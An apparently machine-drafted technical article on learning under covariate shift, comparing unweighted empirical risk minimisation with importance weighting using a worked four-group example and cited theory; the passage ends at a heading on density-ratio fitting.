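# Robust prediction under covariate shift: abstention, importance weighting and empirical risk minimisation compared

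## What covariate shift is and why it needs assumptions

Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs differs between training and later use, but the distribution of labels given the input stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) Most guarantees in machine learning assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and covariate shift violates this assumption.

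*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a hospital that trains a classifier on lung scans from before 2019 to separate normal lungs from abnormal ones. When COVID-19 arrives, the classifier may miss the new abnormalities because its training data contain no COVID scans. The mix of scans has changed, while the meaning of "abnormal" has stayed the same. Many COVID scans show noticeable signs of disease, and a radiologist shown one in 2018 would presumably have called it abnormal.

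A change in the labelling rule is a different problem. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate it with software that detects illegal images. US law defines such images by their content alone, so when spammers invent new kinds of image, the old training data becomes unrepresentative but its labels remain correct. If the legislature changes the law between training and use, the same image gets a different label, and the old label is wrong. It is not always clear which problem one has. If COVID were not visible on a scan, two identical scans could need different labels before and after 2019, and the covariate shift assumption would fail for the lung classifier too.

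### Risk, ratio and overlap

Let P be the distribution of training inputs and Q the distribution of test inputs. (Papers on "domain adaptation", the wider field, usually call them source and target.) Let L(h, x) be the expected loss of a predictor h at input x, averaged over the labels that x can take. Then

- training risk: R_P(h) = Σ P(x) · L(h, x)
- test risk: R_Q(h) = Σ Q(x) · L(h, x)

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs. Covariate shift means that L(h, x) is the same in both lines. Only the weights differ.

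Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) estimates the training risk, which cannot be computed exactly, by averaging the loss over labelled training examples, all weighted equally. It then chooses the predictor with the lowest average from some class of models. If the loss counts mistakes, the risk is the error rate. For predictors that output probabilities, a common choice is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. In base 2, the loss is about 0.15 bits when that probability is 0.9, 1 bit when it is 0.5, and about 3.3 bits when it is 0.1. Log loss therefore penalises confident mistakes heavily, which matters a good deal for inputs unlike any in the training data.

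The density ratio, or importance weight, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) measures how much more common an input is at test time than in training. If P(x) is above zero wherever Q(x) is, weighting the loss by w(x) turns the training risk into the test risk, Σ P(x) · w(x) · L(h, x). Otherwise, the ratio has no finite value at some test inputs, and the weighted sum leaves them out.

Overlap is the extent to which inputs likely under Q also have probability under P. Goldwasser and colleagues fix a constant Λ and count an input as overlapping if Q(x) ≤ Λ · P(x), that is, if w(x) ≤ Λ. An unsupported input is a test input from a region with little or no probability under P.

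A model class is well-specified if it contains the true relation between input and label, and misspecified otherwise. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) shows why this distinction matters under covariate shift, using an argument that goes back to Hidetoshi Shimodaira in 2000. At any single input, the expected log loss of a candidate minus that of the true relation equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predicted label distributions, which is never negative. The true relation therefore has the lowest expected loss at every input, and so the lowest risk under P, Q and any other distribution of inputs. A misspecified class generally has no predictor that is best at every input, so which of its members has the lowest risk depends on the distribution of inputs.

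### Four groups of inputs

Take a population of inputs that fall into four groups, with a label that is either positive or negative.

| Group | P (training) | Q (test) | w = Q/P | P/Q | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 4.4 | 0.225 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.10 | no finite value | 0 | unknown |

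In 1,000 training examples, we expect about 900 from group A, 90 from B, 10 from C and none from D. In 1,000 test inputs, we expect about 100 from A, 400 from B, 400 from C and 100 from D. Groups A, B and C overlap in the sense above once Λ reaches 40. Group D does not overlap for any Λ because, like the COVID scans in 2019, it never appears in training.

### A limited model and missing labels

The table holds two difficulties that are easy to run together.

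One problem is that a limited model can fit the wrong region. Suppose the model must give A, B and C one common probability. No single number matches 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, so ERM chooses a compromise weighted by P, under which A makes up nine tenths of the data. At test time, A is one input in ten. More training data from P does not help, because A would still make up nine tenths of it. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives a geometric version. Training inputs are spread evenly over a square, test inputs fall in one part of it, and the learner may use only straight-line boundaries through a fixed point. Many such lines do equally well on the training distribution. The right choice depends on Q, specifically on which half of the test region holds more of the test inputs. *Domain adaptation: Can quantity compensate for quality?* (2012) proves more generally that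 when the classifier must come from a class fixed in advance, any learner needs data from the test distribution.

The other difficulty is that some regions, such as group D, have no labelled data. A richer model does not help there. Even a well-specified class may contain two relations that agree on A, B and C but differ on D, and both fit the training data equally well, however many examples there are.

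Unlabelled test inputs help with these two difficulties to different degrees. A large batch shows how common each group is at test time, which is the information the limited model lacked. It also shows that one test input in ten comes from D, but not whether inputs in D are positive or negative. Hospital staff might notice a cluster of odd scans within weeks and still not know how to label them.

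The standard error bounds have the same gap. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that nearly all of them contain three terms: the error on the training distribution, a distance between the two input distributions, and a term for how well any single classifier could do on both. Unlabelled samples are enough to estimate the distance, but estimating the last term usually requires at least some labelled test data.

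### Why no method can promise low error for every P and Q

Suppose P and Q have disjoint supports, so that no input is possible under both. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) argue as follows in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Two labelling rules can agree on every training input and give opposite labels on every test input. Covariate shift holds under either rule, because the same rule labels training and test inputs. A learner sees labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, which look the same under both rules, so it produces the same classifier. On each test input, that classifier is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so its two test error rates add up to 1. At least one of them is therefore 1/2 or more, which is no better than random guessing.

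The theorem built on this argument applies to every learner and every sample size. It holds even if we assume that some classifier in the learner's class has low error on both distributions.

Learning can fail even when P and Q look close. Ben-David and colleagues place the training inputs at the odd multiples of a small spacing on a line, all labelled 0, and the test inputs at the even multiples, all labelled 1. The two distributions give almost the same probability to any interval that a threshold classifier can pick out, yet the best threshold for the training data is wrong on nearly every test input. The problem remains if each test point is given a tiny training probability. The supports are then no longer disjoint, but almost nothing changes for a learner with a sample of realistic size.

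Goldwasser and colleagues give another reason for assumptions, which applies even when every test input has some probability under P. Almost any learned classifier makes an error somewhere, and an arbitrary Q may put all its weight on that error. For example, a spammer who finds one image that gets past the classifier can send it a million times. A classifier that must always answer cannot defend against this. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the disjoint-support argument to machines that copy an expert's actions. If the expert meets entirely different situations at test time, even infinite demonstrations from training do not determine what the expert would do there.

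A cap on the density ratio removes the spammer's option. If w(x) ≤ Λ everywhere, then any classifier's test error is at most Λ times its training error, as Ben-David points out, so with Λ = 2 a training error of 1% means a test error of at most 2%. The bound is useful only when training error can come close to zero. In the table above, labels in group A differ from the majority label one time in ten, so every classifier has a training error of at least 0.09, and with Λ = 40 the bound is greater than 1.

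One might still hope that a small ratio and a simple class together settle the matter. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that they do not. Their setting is generous. The labelling rule is the same in training and test, w(x) never exceeds 2, and the learner knows a class of classifiers that contains a perfect one for the test distribution. The class has VC dimension 1, which is to say that it can label single inputs either way but no pair of inputs in all four ways. Even so, for every finite set of possible inputs, of size N, there is such a class for which no algorithm can guarantee test error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ unless the labelled and unlabelled samples together number at least

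√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N), for any ε + δ below 1/2.

For black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, N is 2²⁵⁶. With ε and δ both set to 0.1, the formula requires about 2.6 × 10³⁸ examples.

A small construction shows how this can happen. The possible inputs are split at random into two halves, one labelled positive and the other negative. Training inputs are drawn evenly from both halves, and test inputs from only one. The ratio is 2 on that half, and one of the two constant classifiers, "always positive" or "always negative", is perfect at test time. But until the samples approach √N in size, a test input will rarely coincide with a labelled training input, and the learner has no other way to find out which classifier is right, even though the distributions overlap. Ben-David and colleagues had made much the same point about covariate shift two years earlier: when the possible inputs far outnumber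 the sample, almost any pattern of labels is consistent with the assumption.

How bad this result is depends on what else one knows. Ben-David and Urner's class contains a perfect classifier for the test distribution but not necessarily for the training distribution. If it contained one for the training distribution, ERM would find a good approximation to it, and the cap on the density ratio would keep the test error low too. *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion: if a problem is efficiently learnable without shift, a finite density ratio leaves it learnable with a polynomial number of examples, though that could easily mean orders of magnitude more data. Ben-David and Urner also find settings in which most of the huge sample can be unlabelled test inputs, with no more labelled examples than usual. This fits the construction above, since a large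 enough sample of test inputs will eventually include one that is already labelled.

Another possible assumption is that nearby inputs mostly share a label. Under this assumption, Ben-David gives a guarantee for a very simple method, which labels each test input like its nearest training example, provided that training data are not too sparse where test inputs are dense. But one term of the error bound can shrink very slowly. It shrinks as m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions, so with nine dimensions, reducing that term tenfold takes ten billion times as much data.

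A common objection to worst-case theorems is that the bad cases are rare. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2026) address this by averaging over a distribution of possible combinations of P, Q and labelling rule. Averaging makes the difficulty a matter of degree but does not remove it. They measure how uncertain the test labels remain once the learner has seen both samples, and prove that this uncertainty gives a lower bound on the average risk of any learner. It is sensible to describe the difficulty with group D in the same way, as uncertainty about its labels. If past experience makes one label far more plausible there, a guess may do well, but that knowledge comes from outside the training data.

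### Four responses

Four kinds of method address these difficulties, and they need different information about Q. Ordinary training is ERM on the unweighted labelled examples and needs no information about Q. Reweighting multiplies each training example's loss by w(x), so it needs the density ratio at the training inputs, which usually has to be estimated from unlabelled test inputs. Worst-case prediction minimises test risk under the least favourable labels consistent with the training data. It also needs the ratio, including at the inputs where it must predict. Abstention lets the classifier decline to answer. The form with a guarantee for arbitrary P and Q, known as PQ learning, needs a batch of unlabelled test inputs but no density ratio.

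## The case for ordinary training without correction

The main argument for ordinary training is that a well-specified model needs no correction, even though the method ignores Q. Shimodaira (2000) established this for large samples in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, a paper mostly about when and how to reweight.

### One best predictor for every distribution of inputs

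Let p*(y | x) be the true probability of label y at input x, and let p_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to that label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the model's excess log loss at that input, is then

Σ p*(y | x) · log [ p*(y | x) / p_θ(y | x) ], summed over the labels y.

This divergence, written KL(θ, x), is never negative. The logarithm is concave, so the average of log(p_θ/p*) is at most the log of the average of p_θ/p*, which is log 1 = 0. The divergence is zero only when the two label distributions are the same. In group C, for example, the true probability of a positive label is 0.2. A model that predicts 0.866 has an expected loss of 2.36 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for the true probability, so the divergence is 1.64 bits.

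Now suppose that the model class contains the truth, at parameters θ*. Averaging over inputs gives

- on training inputs: R_P(θ) − R_P(θ*) = Σ P(x) · KL(θ, x)
- on test inputs: R_Q(θ) − R_Q(θ*) = Σ Q(x) · KL(θ, x)

Both sums reach their minimum of zero at θ*, whatever the weights P(x) and Q(x). The same reasoning works for squared loss, where the truth is the average label at each input. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) show that if the model is well-specified, the function fitted by kernel ridge regression converges to the truth under any choice of weights, including equal ones.

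The argument so far has a gap, because other parameters may also bring the first sum to zero, as when two relations agree on A, B and C but differ on D. So P must also identify the parameters, meaning that no other θ fits the training distribution equally well. Identifying a straight line, for example, takes training inputs at two different points, because lines of every slope pass through the average label at a single point.

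With finite data, identification has to hold with some margin. Tian describes this requirement as curvature, meaning that the training risk must rise clearly as the parameters move away from θ*. Otherwise, chance fluctuations in the sample can move the estimate a long way. Given enough curvature, a linear regression on n training examples estimates its parameters with an error of order 1/√n, which adds a term of order 1/n to the squared error at test time, on top of the label noise.

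### Two fits to the four groups

In the running example, we compare a model that must give every input the same probability with a model that has one parameter per group. We assume for now that training data are unlimited.

The constant model minimises log loss by predicting the overall frequency of positive labels in training, which is 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.866. The group model recovers the true values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

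| Group | Q (test) | True probability | Expected loss, constant 0.866 (bits) | Expected loss, one parameter per group (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.6 | 1.28 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.2 | 2.36 | 0.72 |
| A to C, weighted by Q | 0.90 | | 1.51 | 0.72 |

Groups A to C thus contribute 1.51 bits to the constant model's test loss and 0.72 bits to the group model's. No predictor can get below 0.72 bits on these groups, because that much loss comes from the randomness of the labels. ERM reaches this minimum without using Q, although 80% of test inputs come from groups that make up only 10% of training.

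The constant model has an expected training loss of 0.57 bits and the group model 0.52. Someone who compared the two on held-out training data would still choose the right one, but would see a gain of 0.05 bits where the gain at test time is 0.78. A defender of ordinary training would take this as a reason to improve the model and leave the data alone. (If the model has to stay too simple, the argument for equal weights lapses, and reweighting may do better.)

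Neither fit is based on any evidence about group D. The constant model gives D a probability of 0.87 only because it gives every input that probability, and no training example affects the group model's parameter for D.

### What a finite sample costs

Shimodaira's result left two questions open. It describes the limit of very large samples, and it shows that equal weights are best only among methods that weight the likelihood in some way. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, took up both. (Maximum likelihood estimation is ERM with log loss.) They proved that once the number of training examples n passes a certain threshold, the excess test loss, meaning the loss beyond that of the true parameters, is with high probability at most of order

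Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n,

apart from a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are Fisher information matrices, which measure how steeply the expected log loss rises as the parameters move away from the truth. I_S averages over training inputs and I_T over test inputs (the letters stand for "source" and "target"). The inverse of I_S describes how uncertain the training data leave each parameter, and I_T describes how much an error in each parameter costs at test time. The trace, Tr, adds up the products. A parameter contributes a lot if test predictions depend on it heavily and training data say little about it.

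Take a linear regression with two inputs, y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + noise, where the noise has variance 1 and the loss is half the squared error. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and average zero, the Fisher information matrices simply have the variances of the inputs on the diagonal. Suppose that x₁ has variance 1 in both training and test, while x₂ has variance 0.01 in training and 1 at test time. Then

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) = 1/1 + 1/0.01 = 101.

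Without a shift, the trace would be 2, the number of parameters. By a standard large-sample approximation, the average excess loss is the trace divided by 2n. With 1,000 training examples, the excess loss is about 0.05 with the shift and 0.001 without it. The noise contributes 0.5 in either case. Under the shift, it takes about fifty times as much data to match the unshifted accuracy, and nearly all of the extra data is needed to estimate β₂ accurately.

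A shift in the opposite direction makes the problem easier. If x₂ has variance 1 in training and 0.01 at test time, the trace is 1.01, about half its value without a shift. If x₂ does not vary in training, the data do not identify β₂, I_S has no inverse, and the bound does not apply.

The theorem does not require the density ratio to be bounded. In the first version of the regression, with normally distributed inputs, a test input with x₂ = 1 is about 3 × 10²⁰ times as common at test time as in training, yet the trace is only 101. The estimate remains usable because the relationship is a straight line, so a slope learnt from small values of x₂ also applies to large ones. In Ge and colleagues' own linear example, the test inputs have a different average from the training inputs. If there are d inputs, each with variance 1 in training and σ² at test time, and the average moves by a distance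 a, the trace is a² + σ²d. For two inputs with σ² = 1 and a displacement of 3, the trace is 11, and the ratio again has no upper limit.

Ge and colleagues also proved that, for large enough n, every algorithm has an expected excess test loss of at least Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/(50n) for some true parameter value in a given region. This includes algorithms designed with full knowledge of P and Q, so even an exact density ratio cannot improve on ordinary maximum likelihood by more than a constant and the logarithmic factor. The factor of 50 leaves room for practical differences, though, and the result concerns the least favourable parameter value.

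Weighting the likelihood by w(x) can increase the excess loss in this setting. Ge and colleagues show that, when the model is well-specified, the corresponding trace is never smaller for the weighted estimator than for the ordinary one. For example, if groups A, B, C and D are at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale, a logistic regression assumes that the odds of a positive label change by a constant factor with each step. The true odds are 9 to 1 in A, 1.5 to 1 in B and 0.25 to 1 in C, each a sixth of the one before, so this two-parameter model is well-specified on A to C. For those three groups alone, the trace is about 13 with equal weights and about 40 with weights w(x). Reweighting would roughly triple the excess loss, because it lets the ten or so examples from C dominate the fit and nearly discards the 900 from A, which also carry information about the two parameters.

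The group model learns each probability from that group's examples alone, so its trace is the sum of the density ratios, 0.11 + 4.4 + 40, or about 45. With 1,000 examples, the approximation gives an excess loss of about 0.03 bits, far less than the 0.78 bits that separate the group model from the constant one. The approximation is too optimistic for so small a sample, because about 14% of samples of this size contain no positive example from group C. Plain maximum likelihood then gives positives in C a probability of zero, and the first one at test time produces an infinite loss. Some smoothing or regularisation prevents this, but failures of this kind are why the theorem holds only when n is above a threshold.

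### Flexible models and bounded ratios

A model with few parameters may be unable to represent the true function, so it matters whether the argument also holds for more flexible classes. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, studied kernel ridge regression, which chooses a function f from a large, often infinite-dimensional space. It minimises the average squared error on the training data plus a penalty λ‖f‖², where the norm ‖f‖ is larger for less smooth functions. They assume that the true function f* lies in the space, so the model is again well-specified, and that w(x) never exceeds a constant B.

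Under these assumptions, the squared error of the unweighted method on test inputs is, with high probability, at most

4λB‖f*‖² + 80σ²B · (log n / n) · Σ μ_j / (μ_j + λB),

where σ² is the noise level and the μ_j are numbers that describe how large the function space is. The first term is the error from smoothing too much, and the second is the error from fitting noise. Raising λ increases the first and reduces the second. For a space of dimension D and a well-chosen λ, the total is of order σ²BD/n, apart from a logarithmic factor. Ma and colleagues also construct a pair P and Q with ratio at most B for which no method can do better, again apart from logarithms.

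These bounds depend on B and n only through n/B, so a cap of 40, as for groups A to C, can make 40,000 training examples about as useful as 1,000 would be without a shift. Ordinary training suffers this loss, but in the worst case so does every other method. Ordinary training also requires no information about Q except the cap B, which it uses to set λ.

The best value of λ falls as B rises. Smoothing that does little harm where training data are dense can do up to B times as much harm at test time, so the penalty should be weaker when the shift is large. Tuning λ on held-out training data therefore tends to produce too much smoothing. Ge and colleagues mention a 2023 pseudo-label method by Wang that achieves the optimal rate for bounded ratios even when the size of the shift is unknown.

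Ma and colleagues found that a close relative of the method can fail under covariate shift. It minimises the training error over all functions with norm at most 1, instead of adding a penalty. When the true function has norm 1, this constrained method is as good as the penalised version without covariate shift. With a shift, its error on some problems is at least of order B³/n². If B grows in proportion to n^(2/3), that error never shrinks to zero, while the error of the penalised version still falls as n^(−2/9). The constrained method picks the allowed function closest to the data under P, which may be far from the truth under Q. In simulations with 8,000 to 128,000 examples, the penalised method used functions whose norm grew steadily with B, which the constraint would have ruled out. Both methods are forms of unweighted training, so anyone defending ordinary training has to specify which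 one they mean.

Later work broadened the positive result. Fan, Guo and Shi (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift*, proved that a bounded ratio is enough for a family of unweighted methods to achieve optimal rates. One of these methods is gradient descent with early stopping, which replaces the penalty. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* (2025) reports that Feng and colleagues extended Ma and colleagues' analysis to losses other than squared error. Gogolashvili and colleagues cite a similar finding that nearest-neighbour classifiers reach optimal rates without weights if the true relation is smooth enough.

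Ma and colleagues' proof for the unweighted method relies on the ratio w(x) having an upper bound B. Under this bound, every component of the function that affects test error also appears in the training data with at least 1/B of its test strength. This can fail when the ratio is unbounded, so they then weight each example by w(x), cut off at a maximum that grows with the sample size. They prove that this weighted method is optimal up to logarithmic factors whenever the average of w(x)² over training inputs is finite. This method requires knowing w(x) itself, whereas the unweighted method requires only a bound on it.

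This does not show that unweighted training must fail whenever the ratio is unbounded. In an example from Ma and colleagues, test inputs come from a normal distribution with variance 1 and training inputs from one with variance 0.9. The ratio grows without limit in the tails, but the average of w(x)² is about 1.006, compared with exactly 1 for no shift, so weights seem unlikely to matter much there. Fan and colleagues say only that unweighted methods may become suboptimal when the ratio is unbounded. Ge and colleagues need no bound at all, and the difference comes from the type of model. When a model has only two slopes to fit, data from one region help determine its predictions everywhere, whereas a very flexible function can have features that lie entirely where training data are scarce.

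### What the position concedes

All of these guarantees assume that the model class contains the truth, which can be tested only where there are training data. Even within the support of P, the test may be weak. Suppose that a model is right about A and B but gives inputs in C a 0.4 probability of being positive, when the true probability is 0.2. If a training sample of 1,000 includes ten examples from C, two of them positive, that result is only about 2.5 times as probable under 0.2 as under 0.4. The mistake could easily go undetected, even though C makes up 40% of test inputs.

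The training data cannot test the model outside their support. The logistic regression above fits A, B and C exactly, and extending the same pattern to D gives a positive label there a probability of 0.04. If the pattern does hold in D, the model is well-specified on all four groups. The trace with D included is then about 14.5, even though the density ratio at D is infinite, and ordinary training predicts well on a group it has never seen. But if the true probability in D is 0.9, the expected loss there is about 4.2 bits. That adds 0.42 bits to the overall test loss, where a fifty-fifty guess on D would have added 0.10. For the lung classifier, the comparable assumption is that whatever separates normal from abnormal scans before 2019 also does so for COVID scans. That may be reasonable, but it is a medical judgement.

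Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is becoming more relevant because large modern models are expressive enough to nearly contain the truth. This argument has some merit, and Gogolashvili and colleagues likewise suggest that extra parameters bring a misspecified problem closer to a well-specified one. They add, though, that flexible classes can also be misspecified, for instance when the class contains only smooth functions and the true function has jumps.

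The theorem does not carry over easily to large networks. It requires the Fisher information matrix to have an inverse, but in many networks one can double the weights leading into a unit and halve those leading out of it without changing any prediction, so no inverse exists. This redundancy is harmless because test predictions also stay the same. Parameter changes are harmful when they preserve predictions on training inputs but alter those on test inputs, and a very flexible model allows many such changes.

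The required sample sizes are also a problem. In Ge and colleagues' logistic regression example, with d parameters and test inputs displaced by a distance r, the threshold on the sample size is of order d⁴(1 + r⁶). They admit that this may be far from tight, but for 1,000 parameters it exceeds 10¹² examples. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* (2025) therefore describes their result as one for low-dimensional models. How well ERM performs under natural shifts in large networks is a separate, empirical question.

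A more expressive model is therefore more likely to contain the truth, but the training data are less likely to identify its parameters. The model with one parameter per group is certain to contain the truth, but the training data do not identify its parameter for D. The training data identify both parameters of the logistic regression, but that model may be wrong about D. A guarantee for D needs both conditions, so it must rest on an assumption about how the labels in D relate to those in the other groups.

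## The case for reweighting the training data

Reweighting is a remedy for the situation in which the case for ordinary training lapses, that is, when the model is too simple to represent the truth. If an input is forty times as common at test time as in training, each training example of it counts forty times. (Worst-case prediction includes this method as a special case.)

### From training examples to test risk

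Let ℓ(h(x), y) be the loss of a predictor h on an input x with label y. Wherever P(x) is above zero, we can multiply and divide each term of the test risk by it:

- R_Q(h) = Σ Q(x) · p(y | x) · ℓ(h(x), y)
- = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · p(y | x) · ℓ(h(x), y)
- = the average under P of w(x) · ℓ(h(x), y)

We can estimate the last line from labelled training examples. For any predictor fixed in advance, the average of w(x) · ℓ over the training sample is an unbiased estimate of the test risk, even though no example comes from Q.

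The derivation relies on the covariate shift assumption by using the same p(y | x) for training and test data. If p(y | x) changed too, the correct factor would be Q(x, y)/P(x, y), which cannot be determined from unlabelled test inputs. The derivation also needs P to be positive wherever Q is. For continuous inputs, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, state this condition as absolute continuity, meaning that any set of inputs with zero probability under P must also have zero probability under Q.

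Sometimes the weights follow directly from the cause of the imbalance. *Learning under Differing Training and Test Distributions* (Bickel, 2009) gives the example of a bank that wants to predict repayment for all loan applicants but only knows the outcome for those it accepted. If s(x) is the probability of accepting an applicant with features x, then P(x) is proportional to Q(x) · s(x), so the weight is proportional to 1/s(x). A type of applicant that the bank accepts one time in twenty gets twenty times the weight of a type it always accepts. This works only if acceptance depends on the recorded features alone. If loan officers also relied on an impression that predicts repayment, accepted and rejected applicants with the same x would tend to repay at different rates. And if the bank never accepts a certain type of applicant, it has no outcomes for that type to reweight.

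### Convergence without a correct model

Weighted ERM chooses the predictor with the lowest weighted average loss. As the sample grows, each candidate's weighted average loss approaches its test risk. If this convergence is uniform across candidates and one candidate is clearly best, the chosen predictor approaches that candidate, even if the class does not contain the true model. Shimodaira proved a version of this in 2000. As *Stratified Learning* (2021) summarises it, the weighted maximum likelihood estimate converges in probability to the minimiser of the test risk.

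Suppose the true relation is y = x² plus noise and the model is a straight line. Training inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and test inputs with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. The best line for the training distribution is flat, y = 1, because the parabola is symmetric around the training mean. The best line for the test distribution is y = 2x − 0.75. On test inputs, the mean squared error, excluding noise, is about 1.19 for the flat line and 0.125 for the sloping one. As the training set grows, ERM converges to the flat line, while weighted ERM converges to the sloping one using the same examples, with weights that never exceed 3.9.

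The remaining 0.125 comes from using a straight line, and weights cannot reduce it. Weighted ERM finds the best predictor in the class, but that predictor may still be poor.

Ge and colleagues, whose main result favours ordinary training, also give a finite-sample guarantee for the weighted fit under misspecification. They assume that the density ratio is bounded. Once the sample is large enough, the excess test loss over the best member of the class is with high probability at most of order

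Tr(G_w · H_w⁻¹) / n,

apart from a logarithmic factor. H_w measures how steeply the expected test loss rises around the best parameters. G_w measures the noise in the gradient of the weighted loss, and it contains w(x)², so large weights can make the bound much worse. They prove a matching lower bound only for a specially constructed combination of distributions and models. The claim that weighting is optimal under misspecification is therefore much narrower than their claim for maximum likelihood in the well-specified case.

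### Weighted fits to the four groups

In the running example, the weights are 0.11 for A, 4.4 for B and 40 for C. Multiplying them by the training shares of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 gives back the test shares of 0.10, 0.40 and 0.40. A model that must give every input the same probability now minimises log loss at

(0.10 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.2) / 0.90 = 0.41 / 0.90 ≈ 0.46,

where ERM chose 0.866.

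| Group | Share of the ERM objective | Contribution to the weighted objective | Expected loss, ERM constant 0.866 (bits) | Expected loss, weighted constant 0.46 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 1.11 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.36 | 0.93 |
| A to C, weighted by Q | | | 1.51 | 0.89 |

Reweighting reduces the test loss from groups A to C by 0.61 bits, from 1.51 to 0.89. Replacing the constant with the group model would reduce it by 0.78 bits, so reweighting achieves more than three quarters of that reduction without changing the model. Sampling noise offsets very little of the gain here. With 1,000 examples, the large-sample approximation used for ordinary training gives an average excess loss of about 0.013 bits over the best constant.

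But reweighting more than doubles the loss on group A and raises the loss on the training distribution as a whole from 0.57 to 1.10 bits. The weighted model therefore suits only the test population for which the weights were right. If that population later drifts back towards P, ordinary training would have been the better choice.

With one parameter per group, importance weighting gives exactly the same fit as ERM, even in a finite sample. The weighted objective is a sum of one term per group, and each parameter appears only in its own group's term. Multiplying a term by 40 doesn't move its minimum. If two of ten training examples from C are positive, the fitted probability is 0.2 whether each example counts once or forty times.

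### Estimating the ratio

Outside constructed examples, w(x) is usually unknown. The methods below estimate it from the training inputs and a sample of test inputs, without using labels for either.

The oldest approach estimates the two densities separately and divides one by the other. With four groups, this only requires counting. With continuous inputs, a common choice is kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every observed point and averages the bumps. This method fits each density to its own sample, which doesn't ensure that their ratio is accurate. Where P(x) is small, a small error in the denominator can change the weight severalfold. High-dimensional densities are also hard to estimate, and much of what is estimated may not affect the ratio. For example, if the training inputs are standard normal in twenty dimensions, and the test inputs differ only in that the first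 coordinate, x₁, has mean 1, the ratio is exp(x₁ − 0.5). A density estimator still has to model the other nineteen dimensions, even though they cancel in the ratio.

#### A classifier that tells training from test inputs

A second approach replaces density estimation with classification. According to *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025), earlier work on it includes a 1998 paper by Qin. We pool n training inputs with m test inputs and train a probabilistic classifier to tell them apart. Let c(x) be the probability that a pooled input at x came from the training sample. Bayes' theorem gives

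c(x) = n · P(x) / (n · P(x) + m · Q(x)),

and solving for the ratio gives

w(x) = (n/m) · (1/c(x) − 1).

With 1,000 inputs from each distribution, the pool should contain 90 training and 400 test inputs from group B, so c = 90/490 ≈ 0.18 and the weight is 4.4. With only 500 test inputs, c rises to 90/290 ≈ 0.31, but n/m doubles to 2, so the weight is still 4.4. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that over-sampling or under-sampling one side does not change the ratio.

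The classifier learns to tell the samples apart, usually by minimising log loss. The method fails when the classifier's probabilities are wrong, even if it ranks the inputs correctly. In group C, the correct output is 0.024, which gives a weight of 40. An output of 0.05 would give a weight of 19, and an output of 0.012 would give 82. Errors of less than three percentage points can therefore roughly halve or double the influence of the whole group.

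If the classifier is a logistic regression with coefficients v, the ratio is proportional to exp(−v·x). Penalising large coefficients then pulls the weights towards a common value, which gives some protection against extreme weights. Bickel also fitted the ratio and the final predictor in a single optimisation, since errors in one affect the other. In his tests on spam filtering, text classification and landmine detection, this combined method significantly outperformed both unweighted training and separate density estimates. The simpler two-step version performed about as well.

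#### Kernel mean matching

Huang, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, proposed choosing the weights so that the weighted training sample resembles the test sample. Let Φ(x) be a list of features of x, possibly infinitely long. Given training inputs x_i and test inputs x′_j, kernel mean matching finds weights α_i that minimise

‖ (1/n) Σ α_i · Φ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ Φ(x′_j) ‖²,

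where each α_i must lie between 0 and a cap B, and the average weight must be within ε of 1. The computation never writes out the features, because it needs only their inner products, which a kernel function supplies. Standard software for quadratic programming can solve the problem.

If the feature map Φ(x) were just x, the method would match only the averages of the two samples. When both distributions have the same average but test inputs are more spread out, equal weights already match the averages, so the method would correct nothing. Kimura and Hino (2024) note more generally in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* that matching finitely many moments need not recover the true ratio, even with unlimited data. A Gaussian kernel avoids this by matching all moments, but the user must still choose its width.

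That width is difficult to set from data. The method produces weights only at the training inputs, so they cannot be scored directly on held-out inputs. Choosing the width that gives the best final predictor is also difficult, because judging that predictor under covariate shift already requires weights. Bickel proposed an extension to new inputs that makes cross-validation possible.

#### Direct fitting by Kullback–Leibler divergence

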